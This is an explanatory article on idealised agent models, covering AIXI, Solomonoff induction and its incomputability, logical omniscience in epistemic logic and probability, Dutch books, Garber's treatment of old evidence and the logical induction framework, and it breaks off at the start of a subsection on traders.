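# Problems hidden by unbounded models of agents: logical omniscience, Cartesian boundaries and embeddedness

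## Unlimited computing power as an assumption, and AIXI as the standard example

An unbounded model of an agent is a mathematical description that would take an unphysically large, or even infinite, amount of computing power to run. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI learns about an unknown world from what it observes and picks the actions from which it expects the most reward, with no limit on time or memory. Researchers in AI alignment, who look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, use it as a reference point because it fully specifies an extremely capable agent in one line. Arbital's *AIXI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, compares it to a "perfect rolling sphere", which is unrealistic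 but hard to do without for understanding anything messier.

A model agent that can compute anything is never unsure what follows from its own beliefs. AIXI's hypotheses cannot describe AIXI itself, and the mathematics places the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by a stream of inputs and a stream of outputs. People, robots and programs in data centres have finite computing power, sometimes have to predict themselves, and are physically part of the world. Much of the work in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical research on what reasoning and goal pursuit are, has addressed these gaps between the models and real agents.

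### What an unbounded solution is for

An unbounded solution to a problem is a program that would solve it on a computer with unlimited power. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from a position. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every line of play to its end. Nobody could run that program, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what work a chess machine had to do.

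Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that someone who cannot state a program that solves a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about the problem itself, and that faster hardware will not remove the confusion. He therefore recommended what he calls unbounded analysis, which means taking a piece of the alignment problem and looking for a program that would handle it on an impossibly large computer. Requiring a program makes the method rigorous, because a theorist has to say how to calculate "the ideal choice" rather than just write a Greek letter for it. An obvious weakness is that nobody can run the code, so errors that a test would expose can go unnoticed for years.

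Hutter (2003) started from a similar thought in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He observed that unlimited computing power makes some famously hard problems trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because even stating those problems precisely is a challenge. He offered AIXI as a definition of the AI problem as much as a solution to it.

### Solomonoff induction

AIXI's way of learning comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the task as a kind of game in which the universe consists of a predictor and an environment. On each turn, the predictor must state the probability that the next bit will be a 1, and the environment then emits that bit.

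A hypothesis about the environment is a computer program that prints bits. The predictor starts with every possible program and gives each one a weight of 2<sup>−N</sup>, where N is its length in bits. The weight falls with length because there are 2<sup>N</sup> possible programs N bits long, and the more there are, the less weight each can have. The programs must also come from a code in which no valid program is the beginning of another. Otherwise the weights would add up to more than 1, since the one-bit programs 0 and 1 would already add up to 1.

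Three toy hypotheses are enough to show the updating. Their lengths are invented.

| Program | Length | Prior weight | Share before any data | Share after the data 0 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 64/81 (79%) | 0 |
| Alternate 0 and 1 for ever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 16/81 (20%) | 16/17 (94%) |
| Alternate for six bits, then print 1 for ever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1/81 (1%) | 1/17 (6%) |

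All three programs print 0 first, so the first bit doesn't change their shares. For the second bit, the mixture gives a 79% probability to another 0, which the shortest program predicts. The bit is 1, so the predictor discards the shortest program and divides its share between the other two in proportion to their weights. Both remaining programs predict the next four bits, 0 1 0 1, so their shares don't change. For the seventh bit, the mixture gives a probability of 16/17 to 0. If the bit is 1 instead, the predictor discards the alternating program, leaving only the nine-bit program.

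Hypotheses can also be probabilistic. The predictor then multiplies a program's weight by the probability the program assigned to the observed bit. A four-bit program for a fair coin would start with a weight of 1/16, lose half of it with every bit, and have 1/1024 after six bits, compared with 1/32 for the alternating program.

With every program on the list, the total weight behind a string x is

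$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

where |p| is the length of program p and U is a universal machine, one that can run any program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, describe M(x) as the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its input is a series of coin flips. To predict the next bit, one divides M of the longer string by M of the string so far.

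This sum includes every computable predictor P, with a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup> if P takes n bits to write down. The mixture therefore gives any string at least 2<sup>−n</sup> times the probability that P gives it, so its total surprise, measured in bits, never exceeds P's by more than n, however long the string. Leike and Hutter also report that if a predictor that knows the true distribution makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term of the order of √E.

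The guarantee does not make the prior objective, because program lengths depend on the choice of U, and a sufficiently contrived machine can give almost any hypothesis a short code. Evidence will eventually overcome the bias, but this can take a long time if the machine is bad enough.

If the table also includes a four-bit program that prints 0 1 and then computes forever without printing anything more, that program has weight 1/16, or 32/512. After the data 0 1, the surviving weight is 49/512, of which 17/512 belongs to programs that print 0 next and none to programs that print 1. The probabilities of the two possible next bits therefore add up to 17/49, about 35%, and the rest is the probability that no next bit comes. A function whose probabilities can fall short in this way is called a semimeasure. Formally, its value on the empty string is at most 1, and its value on x is at least the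 sum of its values on x0 and x1; an ordinary probability measure requires equality in both places. Removing the silent programs would eliminate the shortfall, but no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever print again. People often informally interpret the missing probability as the chance that the environment has ended, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) works out the consequences of treating it as a chance of death.

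### AIXI's rule for choosing actions

Hutter's contribution was to let the predictor act. In each cycle t the agent sends out an action a<sub>t</sub> and gets back a percept e<sub>t</sub>, which consists of an observation o<sub>t</sub> and a reward r<sub>t</sub>, a number between 0 and 1. A hypothesis ν is now a program that takes in the actions so far and gives probabilities for the percepts. With a lifetime of m cycles, AIXI's rule is

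$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- ν(e<sub>1:m</sub> ‖ a<sub>1:m</sub>) is the probability that environment ν gives to the whole series of percepts, from the first cycle to the last, if the agent takes the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub>. The past is part of that series, so an environment that made the agent's actual history improbable contributes little. This does the work of updating.
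- w<sub>ν</sub> is the prior weight of ν, 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup>, where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program for ν. The sum over ν is Solomonoff's mixture again, adapted to an environment that reacts.
- r<sub>t</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub> is the reward still to come.
- Each Σ over a percept averages over what the agent might receive, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because a later action may depend on everything the agent has seen by then.
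- arg max returns the action itself instead of its value, and the agent carries it out.

Versions with an unlimited lifetime replace the plain sum of rewards with a discounted one, in which later rewards count for less. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) prints the sum over ν to the left of the later maximisations. Read literally, this order would let the agent choose its later actions separately for each environment, as though it were about to find out which one it was in.

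A game from Shane Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) illustrates the rule. In each cycle two coins are tossed, and the player earns 1 for correctly guessing the number of heads. Suppose the agent has only two hypotheses: the coins are fair, with a weight of 3/4, or they are crooked and always show two heads, with a weight of 1/4. If the game lasts one cycle, the expected reward is 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375 for guessing one head and 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.4375 for guessing two. The agent therefore guesses two, even though it gives more weight to fair coins, for which one is the best guess. Over more cycles, it would update the weights. Two heads would raise the weight of the crooked hypothesis to 4/7, while any other result would rule it out, and the agent would guess one from then on. AIXI makes the same calculation over every environment a program can describe.

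AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments under its prior, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, and it balances exploration against exploitation without a separate setting for doing so. The average can hide failures in particular environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that a badly chosen universal prior can stop AIXI from ever converging to optimal action, contrary to an earlier conjecture that it would come to act optimally in any computable environment. The paper adds that deliberate exploration helps. The choice of U adds only a finite amount to a pure predictor's total surprise, but it can permanently worsen an agent's actions. This is because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, while an agent that wrongly expects an action to go badly may never try it.

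### A measure of intelligence with AIXI at the top

Legg and Hutter also turned the average into a yardstick. In *Universal Intelligence* they begin with an informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and arrive at

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ ranges over computable environments, and V is the total reward that π can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter sum only over environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so they don't have to choose a discount rate. They need unequal weights because infinitely many environments can't all have the same probability, and they cite Occam's razor for giving simpler environments more weight. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives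 58 next.

They distinguish intelligence from luck. Suppose a questioner points to one banknote after another and hands each one over if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, the intelligent answer is yes, even if, unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who accepts that note. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Under the weighting, a player who reasons well from the evidence scores higher on average across worlds, despite losing in perverse ones.

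AIXI gets the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure by construction, because its prior uses the same weights as the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure. If that is right, AIXI's top score shows little more than that its prior matches one particular choice of weights. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, also notes that the score is only asymptotically computable, so that building a usable test from it takes further work.

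### Degrees of incomputability

No program can compute AIXI exactly, but some incomputable things are closer to reach than others.

A number is *computable* if a program can print it to any requested accuracy and then stop. It is *lower semicomputable* if a program can print an endless series of rising lower bounds that approach it, without indicating how far away they still are. Solomonoff's M(x) is lower semicomputable because a program can run all programs side by side and add each one's weight to a total when it prints x. A quantity is *limit computable* if a program can print a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, where the guesses can move up or down and nothing signals that they have arrived. Whether a given program ever halts is a limit-computable question, because a second program can answer "no" until the first halts and then switch to "yes". The answer changes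 at most once and the final one is right, but a "no" never guarantees that the program won't halt later. Solomonoff's predictions are also limit computable. Each is a ratio of two rising numbers, so the estimate can rise or fall before it settles.

Leike and Hutter propose that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable. An ordinary machine cannot approximate anything beyond that level, and an ideal that cannot be approximated is useless as a guide to practice. They then show where AIXI falls relative to this requirement.

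A short argument by contradiction shows that AIXI is not computable. Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. Then another program could be an environment that simulates this policy, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the simulation predicts, and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle from the agent's first deviation onward. This environment is computable, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses with some positive weight w. In this environment, AIXI learns to predict its own run of zero rewards, and the value it expects falls below w. Deviating would be worth at least w. An optimal agent would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computed AIXI's policy.

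Whether AIXI is at least limit computable depends on details of its definition. The original version with an infinite horizon is not, and Leike and Hutter trace the failure to two causes. The first is that two actions can have exactly the same value. No matter how closely the estimates for both agree, this never proves that the values are equal, so the choice never becomes final. The second is that semimeasures can give some probability to histories that end, while the original formula counts only the rewards in histories that go on for ever. Suppose one action pays 1 and then the environment ends, while the other pays a tiny amount and the environment continues with no further reward. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the 1, but the original formula picks the tiny amount because it ignores rewards in the history that ends.

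Two changes remove both causes. An agent that only has to come within some small ε of the best value need not resolve ties, and a recursive definition of value counts every reward that the agent actually receives. With both changes, Leike and Hutter obtain an infinite-horizon AIXI that is limit computable on every universal machine, and ε can shrink towards zero over time. They prove that AIXI is not limit computable only for the original infinite-horizon formula, with a universal machine built for the proof. For finite lifetimes, and for exactly optimal agents under the recursive definition, they place AIXI at most one level above limit computable, and their only negative result is that it is not computable.

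### Very large is not infinite

Hutter's own answer to incomputability was AIXItl, a variant that considers only programs of length at most l that run for at most t steps per cycle. As he describes it in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the algorithm goes through every possible proof up to a fixed length before it acts, and keeps the policies it can prove never overrate the reward they will earn. Then, in each cycle, it runs these policies and follows the one that claims the highest reward. The computation per cycle grows as 2<sup>l</sup> × t. Hutter writes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the best conceivable result would have been an agent that runs within time t and is at least as intelligent as every other agent that does, but such an agent may not exist. AIXItl falls short of that result by the factor of 2<sup>l</sup>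 in its computation time.

For programs of a thousand bits, 2<sup>l</sup> is about 10<sup>301</sup>, while the visible universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The number is still finite, so AIXItl, unlike AIXI, could run on a large enough ordinary computer.

Critics of unbounded analysis object to comparing Solomonoff induction with Shannon's exhaustive search for chess. Shannon's search is finite, and a shallow version ran on real machines and played passably. Solomonoff induction requires infinite computation, and its cut-down versions tend to be either useless or too large to run in our universe. A sceptic about machine reasoning could therefore accept all of Solomonoff's mathematics and still say that no possible technology could do what it describes.

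The objection is sound for exact Solomonoff induction. Limit computability weakens it somewhat, because a procedure that runs all programs up to length N for N steps, and keeps raising N, will eventually converge on the correct prediction. But this procedure cannot provide an error bound, because a short program that has printed nothing after a trillion steps may begin to reproduce the data on the next one, and its weight would overturn the prediction. Assuming a computer that could finish the infinite calculation does not fully solve the problem either. A world containing such a computer would include things that no program on Solomonoff's list can describe, and the guarantees require the true world to be on the list.

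### Too much computing, or something missing

An idealised agent can be unrealistic because it calculates too much, or because its world lacks something that the real world has. AIXI has both faults, which makes them easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Better algorithms and larger machines reduce the first, and Soares points to computable approximations of AIXI that had already given interesting results by 2011. More computing power does not fix the second. In Hutter's formal set-up, the agent and the environment are two machines that share an input tape and an output tape, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. However fast the machines run, the environment cannot access the agent's work tape, so AIXI cannot represent the possibility that a falling anvil might crush the computer it runs on. Soares argues that general intelligence would reduce to approximating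 AIXI if real agents faced the problem that Hutter formalised, but he thinks they face a different one.

Yudkowsky gives two warning signs that an idealisation has failed to clarify what it was meant to explain. One is that the theorist has simplified away the confusing part. For example, suppose someone asks how an agent could trust a modified version of itself, and the proposed answer is an agent that simulates its successor exactly and checks what it will do. This works on paper only because the agent is larger than its successor, but the question was how to trust a successor at least as capable as the agent itself. Yudkowsky recommends stating exactly what the model left out and requiring the next attempt to include it.

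The other sign is a residual term, a quantity in the formula that contains the confusing part of the problem and that nobody knows how to calculate. A theorist troubled by the anvil might write that the agent adds up the effects of its actions on its future percepts and rewards, plus a term for every effect that alters or destroys the agent's own processing. The equation now looks complete, but it no longer specifies a program, even for a computer with unlimited power. Yudkowsky adds that both signs come with another symptom, which is that the paper was very easy to write.

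## Logical omniscience: knowing every consequence of one's beliefs

An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every logical consequence of what it believes. AIXI has this property because its hypotheses are programs, and its formula uses each program's exact output, however long that takes to compute. AIXI can be unsure which program describes its world, but never what a given program will do. The assumption is older than AIXI and is built into both probability theory and the standard logic of knowledge.

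The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka laid the foundations of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, in a 1962 book. He thought of knowledge as dividing possible worlds into those compatible with what a person knows and those incompatible with it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*). On this view, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent cannot rule out. If White can force a win in chess, that follows from the rules, so it is true in every world with those rules. Anyone who knows the rules would then count as knowing that White can force a win, although nobody has worked out whether White can.

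Two principles produce this result. One is axiom K, in which the letter K stands for "the agent knows that":

$$K(\varphi\rightarrow\psi)\rightarrow(K\varphi\rightarrow K\psi)$$

By axiom K, an agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. By the principle of necessitation, the agent knows every theorem of the logic. Whenever φ logically implies ψ, the statement "φ implies ψ" is a theorem, so the agent knows it. It follows from axiom K that if the agent knows φ, it also knows ψ. Logicians call this closure under logical consequence.

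The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains why axiom K is hard to remove. Other principles, such as "whoever knows something knows that they know it", hold only if the relation between possible worlds has a particular property, so a theorist can drop the principle by no longer requiring that property. Axiom K holds whatever properties the relation has. Hintikka offered two responses to the problem of logical omniscience, and the logician Max Cresswell offered a third. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's fail and that Cresswell's, once amended, becomes a model that treats knowledge as a stock of sentences. Such a stock can omit consequences of the sentences in it, but the model doesn't explain why someone who knows one thing ought to know another.

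In probability theory, the assumption is an axiom that every logical truth has probability 1, so if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Any statement about a particular digit of pi either follows from the definition of pi or contradicts it, so its probability can only be 1 or 0. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit and gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of 1/10 violates the axioms of probability.

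### Logical and empirical uncertainty

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate logical uncertainty with a black box that has one input chute and two output chutes. A ball goes in, and a complicated machine inside drops it into one of the two outputs. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box is empirically uncertain about where the ball will come out, while someone who has the full blueprint but can't trace the ball's path through the levers and ramps is logically uncertain. Standard probability theory covers only the empirical uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knew the mechanism would also know where the ball comes out.

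Both people could find out by dropping a ball into the box, but the person without the blueprint lacks a fact about the world, while the person with it has all the relevant facts and lacks only the time or ability to work out what they imply. The second kind of ignorance can occur on any scale. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to describing agents that are part of their own world, points out that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe, yet be able to infer the consequences only very roughly.

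### A bet on a digit of pi

*Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a 1967 paper by the philosopher Ian Hacking, addresses a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage. A person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with probability theory, even if the computation would cost more than the prize.

Suppose a bet pays 10 for naming the digit correctly, and computing it first costs 1. The expected gains are as follows.

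| | Answer at once | Compute, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that hasn't worked out the digit | 10 × 1/10 = 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Logically omniscient agent | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The uncertain agent gains 8 by computing first. The omniscient agent already knows the digit, so it would only lose 1 by computing. Computing doesn't help it in any other decision either, because it has nothing left to work out. A model of such an agent therefore cannot represent the choice to stop and think.

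Standard decision theory can handle a very similar choice. If a machine prints a random digit and seals it in an envelope, and opening the envelope costs 1, then under the theory guessing is worth 1 and opening the envelope first is worth 9. These are the same values that the uncertain agent has for pi. The theory can produce them for the envelope because it allows an agent to be uncertain about what the machine printed, but not about pi.

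If computing the digit costs 12, computing loses 2 and guessing still gains 1, so a sensible person guesses. Computing is worthwhile only when it costs less than 9. That threshold depends on the 1/10 chance of a correct guess, a probability that the axioms forbid. A theory of when to think therefore needs probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has settled. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets on such statements with tools from probability and the theory of algorithms. He also discusses the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs, which would establish a result only with high probability, and says they would be inherently subjective.

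### Why the Dutch book argument requires omniscience

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms of probability uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. They would consider 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend 1.20 and get back 1 whatever the weather.

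In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber gives the general rule that a person's degrees of belief are coherent if no series of bets that accords with them would lose in every possible state of the world. A standard theorem shows that coherent degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability.

The requirement of omniscience comes from the words "every possible state of the world". Suppose the distant digit of pi is 7, and someone who gives each possible value a probability of 1/10 pays 1 for a ticket that pays 10 if the digit is 3. Pi has the same digits in every possible world, so the ticket loses in all of them. By the definition, this person has accepted a Dutch book, even though their ten probabilities add up to 1 and the price was fair given what they knew. Avoiding every such loss requires giving probability 0 to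 every false mathematical statement.

Both people are sure to lose money, but the one with two rain tickets can discover this by adding up the prices, while the one with the pi ticket would have to compute the digit. *Embedded Agency* concludes more generally that an agent can guard against all Dutch books only if it knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Otherwise, someone who has worked out more of them can take its money. A possible remedy is to count only bets whose results can be computed quickly. This is one of the ideas behind the algorithm in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which assigns probabilities to unproved statements.

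### Three ways to weaken the requirement

Hacking's remedy was to count something as possible for a person if they don't know that it is false. The pi ticket is then no longer a certain loss for someone who hasn't computed the digit, and people need to be certain only of things they know. Hacking also allowed that someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without having put the two together and concluded B.

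Tying coherence to a person's knowledge of logic makes the standard easier to meet the less the person thinks, because someone who never draws a conclusion can't be accused of ignoring it. Garber also objected that this approach preserves little of the mathematical structure that makes probability theory useful, and that it makes the theory depend on the notion of knowledge, which philosophers find hard to define.

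Garber's own proposal started from a problem raised by another philosopher, Clark Glymour. In 1915, Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. But if h is the theory and e is evidence that is already certain, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(h)\,P(e\mid h)}{P(e)}=\frac{P(h)\times 1}{1}=P(h)$$

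The evidence leaves the probability of the theory unchanged. This seems wrong, because the calculation about Mercury gave Einstein more confidence in his theory.

According to Garber, Einstein became more confident because he discovered that the theory implied the anomaly. A logically omniscient Einstein would have seen this as soon as he wrote down his equations. Garber argued that the Mercury case shows omniscience to be inadequate even for a theory of learning from observation, where philosophers had usually accepted it as a necessary simplification. He also thought it absurd for a theory to call people irrational if they don't know the smallest prime above a million, but not if they don't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

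The Mercury case remains a problem even if we let people be incoherent until they discover that h implies e, and then have them set P(e | h) to 1 and adjust their other beliefs to match. Since e was already certain, P(e | h) was already 1, so this changes nothing.

Garber instead treated probability theory as a pocket calculator for one problem at a time. The user enters only the relevant sentences, which can include "h implies e". Garber treated this sentence as a single unit with no internal structure, so it is true in some possible states and false in others, and a coherent user can be unsure about it. To make it behave like an implication, he added the rule that e must be true wherever h and "h implies e" are both true. He proved that even with this rule, almost every statement of the form "A implies B" can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

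In his numerical example, e is already certain and the other probabilities are as follows.

| | h implies e | h does not imply e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The theory h starts with a probability of 0.4. When the scientist discovers that h implies e, only the first column remains, and the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

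Garber's solution is partial. The user must still recognise every statement that is true only because of how "and", "or" and "not" combine its parts. Checking a combination of 100 sentences by brute force takes about 10<sup>30</sup> cases. The numbers in the table can also be chosen largely freely. With both totals fixed at 0.4, Garber's construction allows the new probability of h to be anything above 0.4 and up to 1. Moving more probability out of the top left cell would even make the discovery count against the theory, without breaking any rule. Garber has therefore shown that a coherent person can gain confidence in the way Einstein did, but not that they should. He acknowledged that someone would have to check whether the historical cases fit. Glymour agreed that discovering a logical connection was what mattered, but he thought a theory of evidence should describe the connection itself,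 and he considered the change in degrees of belief the least interesting part.

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), the logician Haim Gaifman defines coherence over a limited set of sentences and requires probabilities to respect only the logical connections that the reasoner has the resources to establish. Someone betting on a digit of pi they have not calculated must respect the easily seen fact that it cannot be both 3 and 7, but may still give each possible digit a probability of 1/10. The drawback is that a probability then depends on which sentences the reasoner is considering. A larger set can reveal new connections that force the old probabilities to change, and coherence within the smaller set does not determine what the new probabilities should be.

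### Why updating on proofs is not enough

An obvious repair is to treat mathematics like any other subject. Solomonoff induction starts with all computable hypotheses and discards those that the data refute. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar approach for mathematics, in which a reasoner starts with every assignment of true and false to mathematical statements that looks consistent so far, gives each a weight, and discards assignments as it proves theorems that contradict them. Ideally, this leads to a coherent distribution over complete theories, each of which settles every mathematical question without contradiction.

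No program can compute such a distribution for a subject as rich as arithmetic. Suppose a program computed coherent probabilities for all arithmetical sentences, with probability 1 for every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A second program could then go through the sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation. Given everything accepted so far, the probabilities of the two add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The second program calculates both with increasing precision until one is definitely above 1/3, and accepts that one.

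After n steps, the sentences the second program has accepted have a joint probability greater than (1/3)<sup>n</sup>. A coherent distribution gives contradictions probability 0, so the accepted sentences never contradict the axioms. The second program would therefore settle every arithmetical question without contradiction. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, implies that no program can do this if the axioms are consistent, so the first program cannot exist either.

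A theorist must therefore choose between a distribution that no program can compute and one that is incoherent somewhere. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), which Hutter wrote with colleagues, takes the first option and proves that distributions meeting a list of desirable criteria exist. But Soares and Fallenstein report a later proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that the resulting prior cannot even be computably approximated. The prior is therefore further from being computable than the versions of AIXI that are limit computable.

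The alternative is to start with computable beliefs that are not fully coherent and correct them with each new proof. These beliefs need not settle down as proofs accumulate. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to a statement φ that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Some statements provably follow from φ even though the agent gives them a probability of only about 1/2 or less, conditional on φ. Otherwise, the agent's probabilities would provide a general method for distinguishing the consequences of φ from the statements that contradict it, and logicians have proved that no such method exists.

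Let ψ be a statement of this kind. When the agent sees a proof that φ implies ψ, it discards the cases where φ is true and ψ is false. If these made up half the weight of φ, the odds on φ fall from 1:1 to 1:2, a probability of 1/3. A second such proof lowers the probability to 1/5. The negation of φ also implies unexpected statements, and four proofs of such implications would raise the probability from 1/5 to 4/5. Someone who chooses the order of the proofs can push the agent's belief up and down forever without telling it anything false, which Demski calls trolling.

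This argument shows that a bad order of proofs exists, but not that proofs found in ordinary research would have the same effect. *Embedded Agency* makes the stronger claim that beliefs swing wildly as the agent conditions on more and more true mathematics. It gives no proof, and it makes an exception for restricted subjects and well-chosen priors.

In 2018, Demski described a solution that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. It is a computable prior whose probabilities converge regardless of the order in which proofs arrive, because the agent conditions on more than the theorem itself.

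Logical uncertainty also interferes with learning from observation. To update a hypothesis by Bayes' rule, an agent needs the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. If the hypothesis is a program that takes a trillion steps to produce its next prediction, an agent that can run only a billion steps doesn't know whether the latest observation supports or refutes it. Physicists are in the same position when they have a new theory's equations but haven't yet solved them for the case they measured.

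### Is omniscience a harmless ideal?

Some philosophers defend logical omniscience as a standard of ideal rationality that nobody meets but that people approach by thinking longer. *Embedded Agency* accepts part of this defence. It imagines a programmer who complains that a theorist's model could never run, and a theorist who replies that the model is meant to explain something, not to run. The paper supports the theorist's reply but objects that removing the limits on computing can also change the problem under study.

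In the pi bet, the defence holds for how well an agent can do but not for how it should behave. If the cost of computing the digit falls from 1 to 0.01, a real agent's gain rises from 9 to 9.99, close to the omniscient agent's 10, so omniscience is a good approximation as a benchmark for performance. But the two agents' behaviour does not converge, because the real agent should compute the digit before answering however low the cost, and the omniscient agent never should. A designer who uses the omniscient agent as a guide to when a machine should compute will therefore be wrong whenever the cost is below 9.

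The defence also assumes that more thinking brings an agent's beliefs closer to the ideal. Demski's argument shows that this depends on how the agent updates, because an agent that conditions on true theorems in the simplest way can keep changing its mind forever.

A further difficulty is that a world containing the agent becomes harder to predict as the agent grows, because the agent's own computations are among the things to predict. The digits of pi, by contrast, do not become harder to compute when computers get faster, so extra power steadily reduces an agent's ignorance of them. If two programs each try to predict the other by running a copy of it, each copy starts running a copy of its opponent, and neither program ever finishes, however fast it runs. *Embedded Agency* concludes that agents that are part of their own world need more than approximate solutions to AIXI's problem, because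 some of their problems are "different in kind". For example, a logically omniscient agent that knew its own source code would already know which action it was going to choose.

This objection is strongest for agents that must predict themselves or others like them. It is much weaker for problems like calculating a distant digit of pi or the load on a bridge. In those cases, more computing reliably brings an agent closer to the right answer, and the ideal mainly leaves out the computation needed to get there.

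## Logical induction: probabilities for statements not yet proved

Hacking, Garber and Gaifman showed how someone can be uncertain about mathematics without being incoherent. They did not explain which probabilities to hold, or how these should change with more thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate how they should change with a ten-sided die and the tenth digit of the square root of 10. After a minute, a person might give a 10% chance both to the die showing a 7 and to the digit being a 7. A day of thinking should leave the probability for the die unchanged but lower the probability for the digit to about 1%. Unlimited thinking should lower it to 0, because the digit isn't a 7.

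The 2016 paper *Logical Induction*, written at MIRI, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, and revises them at each step. An ordinary computer could run it, given enough time. For many families of statements, the algorithm eventually assigns accurate probabilities long before anyone could prove the statements one by one.

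### Prices, proofs and traders

The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays 1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at a price equal to its probability for φ. A slow deductive process, such as a community of mathematicians adding checked proofs to a database, publishes a growing list of theorems. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it agrees with the theorems published by that day and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still contain contradictions that nobody has found.

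A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula for how many shares to buy or sell given the prices so far. The trader must produce the strategy for day n in polynomial time, so its running time can grow like n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>10</sup> but not like 2<sup>n</sup>. The number of shares must also vary continuously with the prices, without jumps.

A trader's net worth depends on which sentences turn out to be true, so it can differ between plausible worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the prices if the set

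$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n)\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here T<sub>i</sub> is the trade on day i, including the cash paid or received, D<sub>n</sub> is the list of theorems on day n, and 𝒫𝒞(D<sub>n</sub>) is the set of worlds plausible on that day. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets it. In a shorter version, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, put the requirement roughly as a ban on unlimited profits for any such strategy with "finite risk tolerance".

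### One trader and one mispriced pattern

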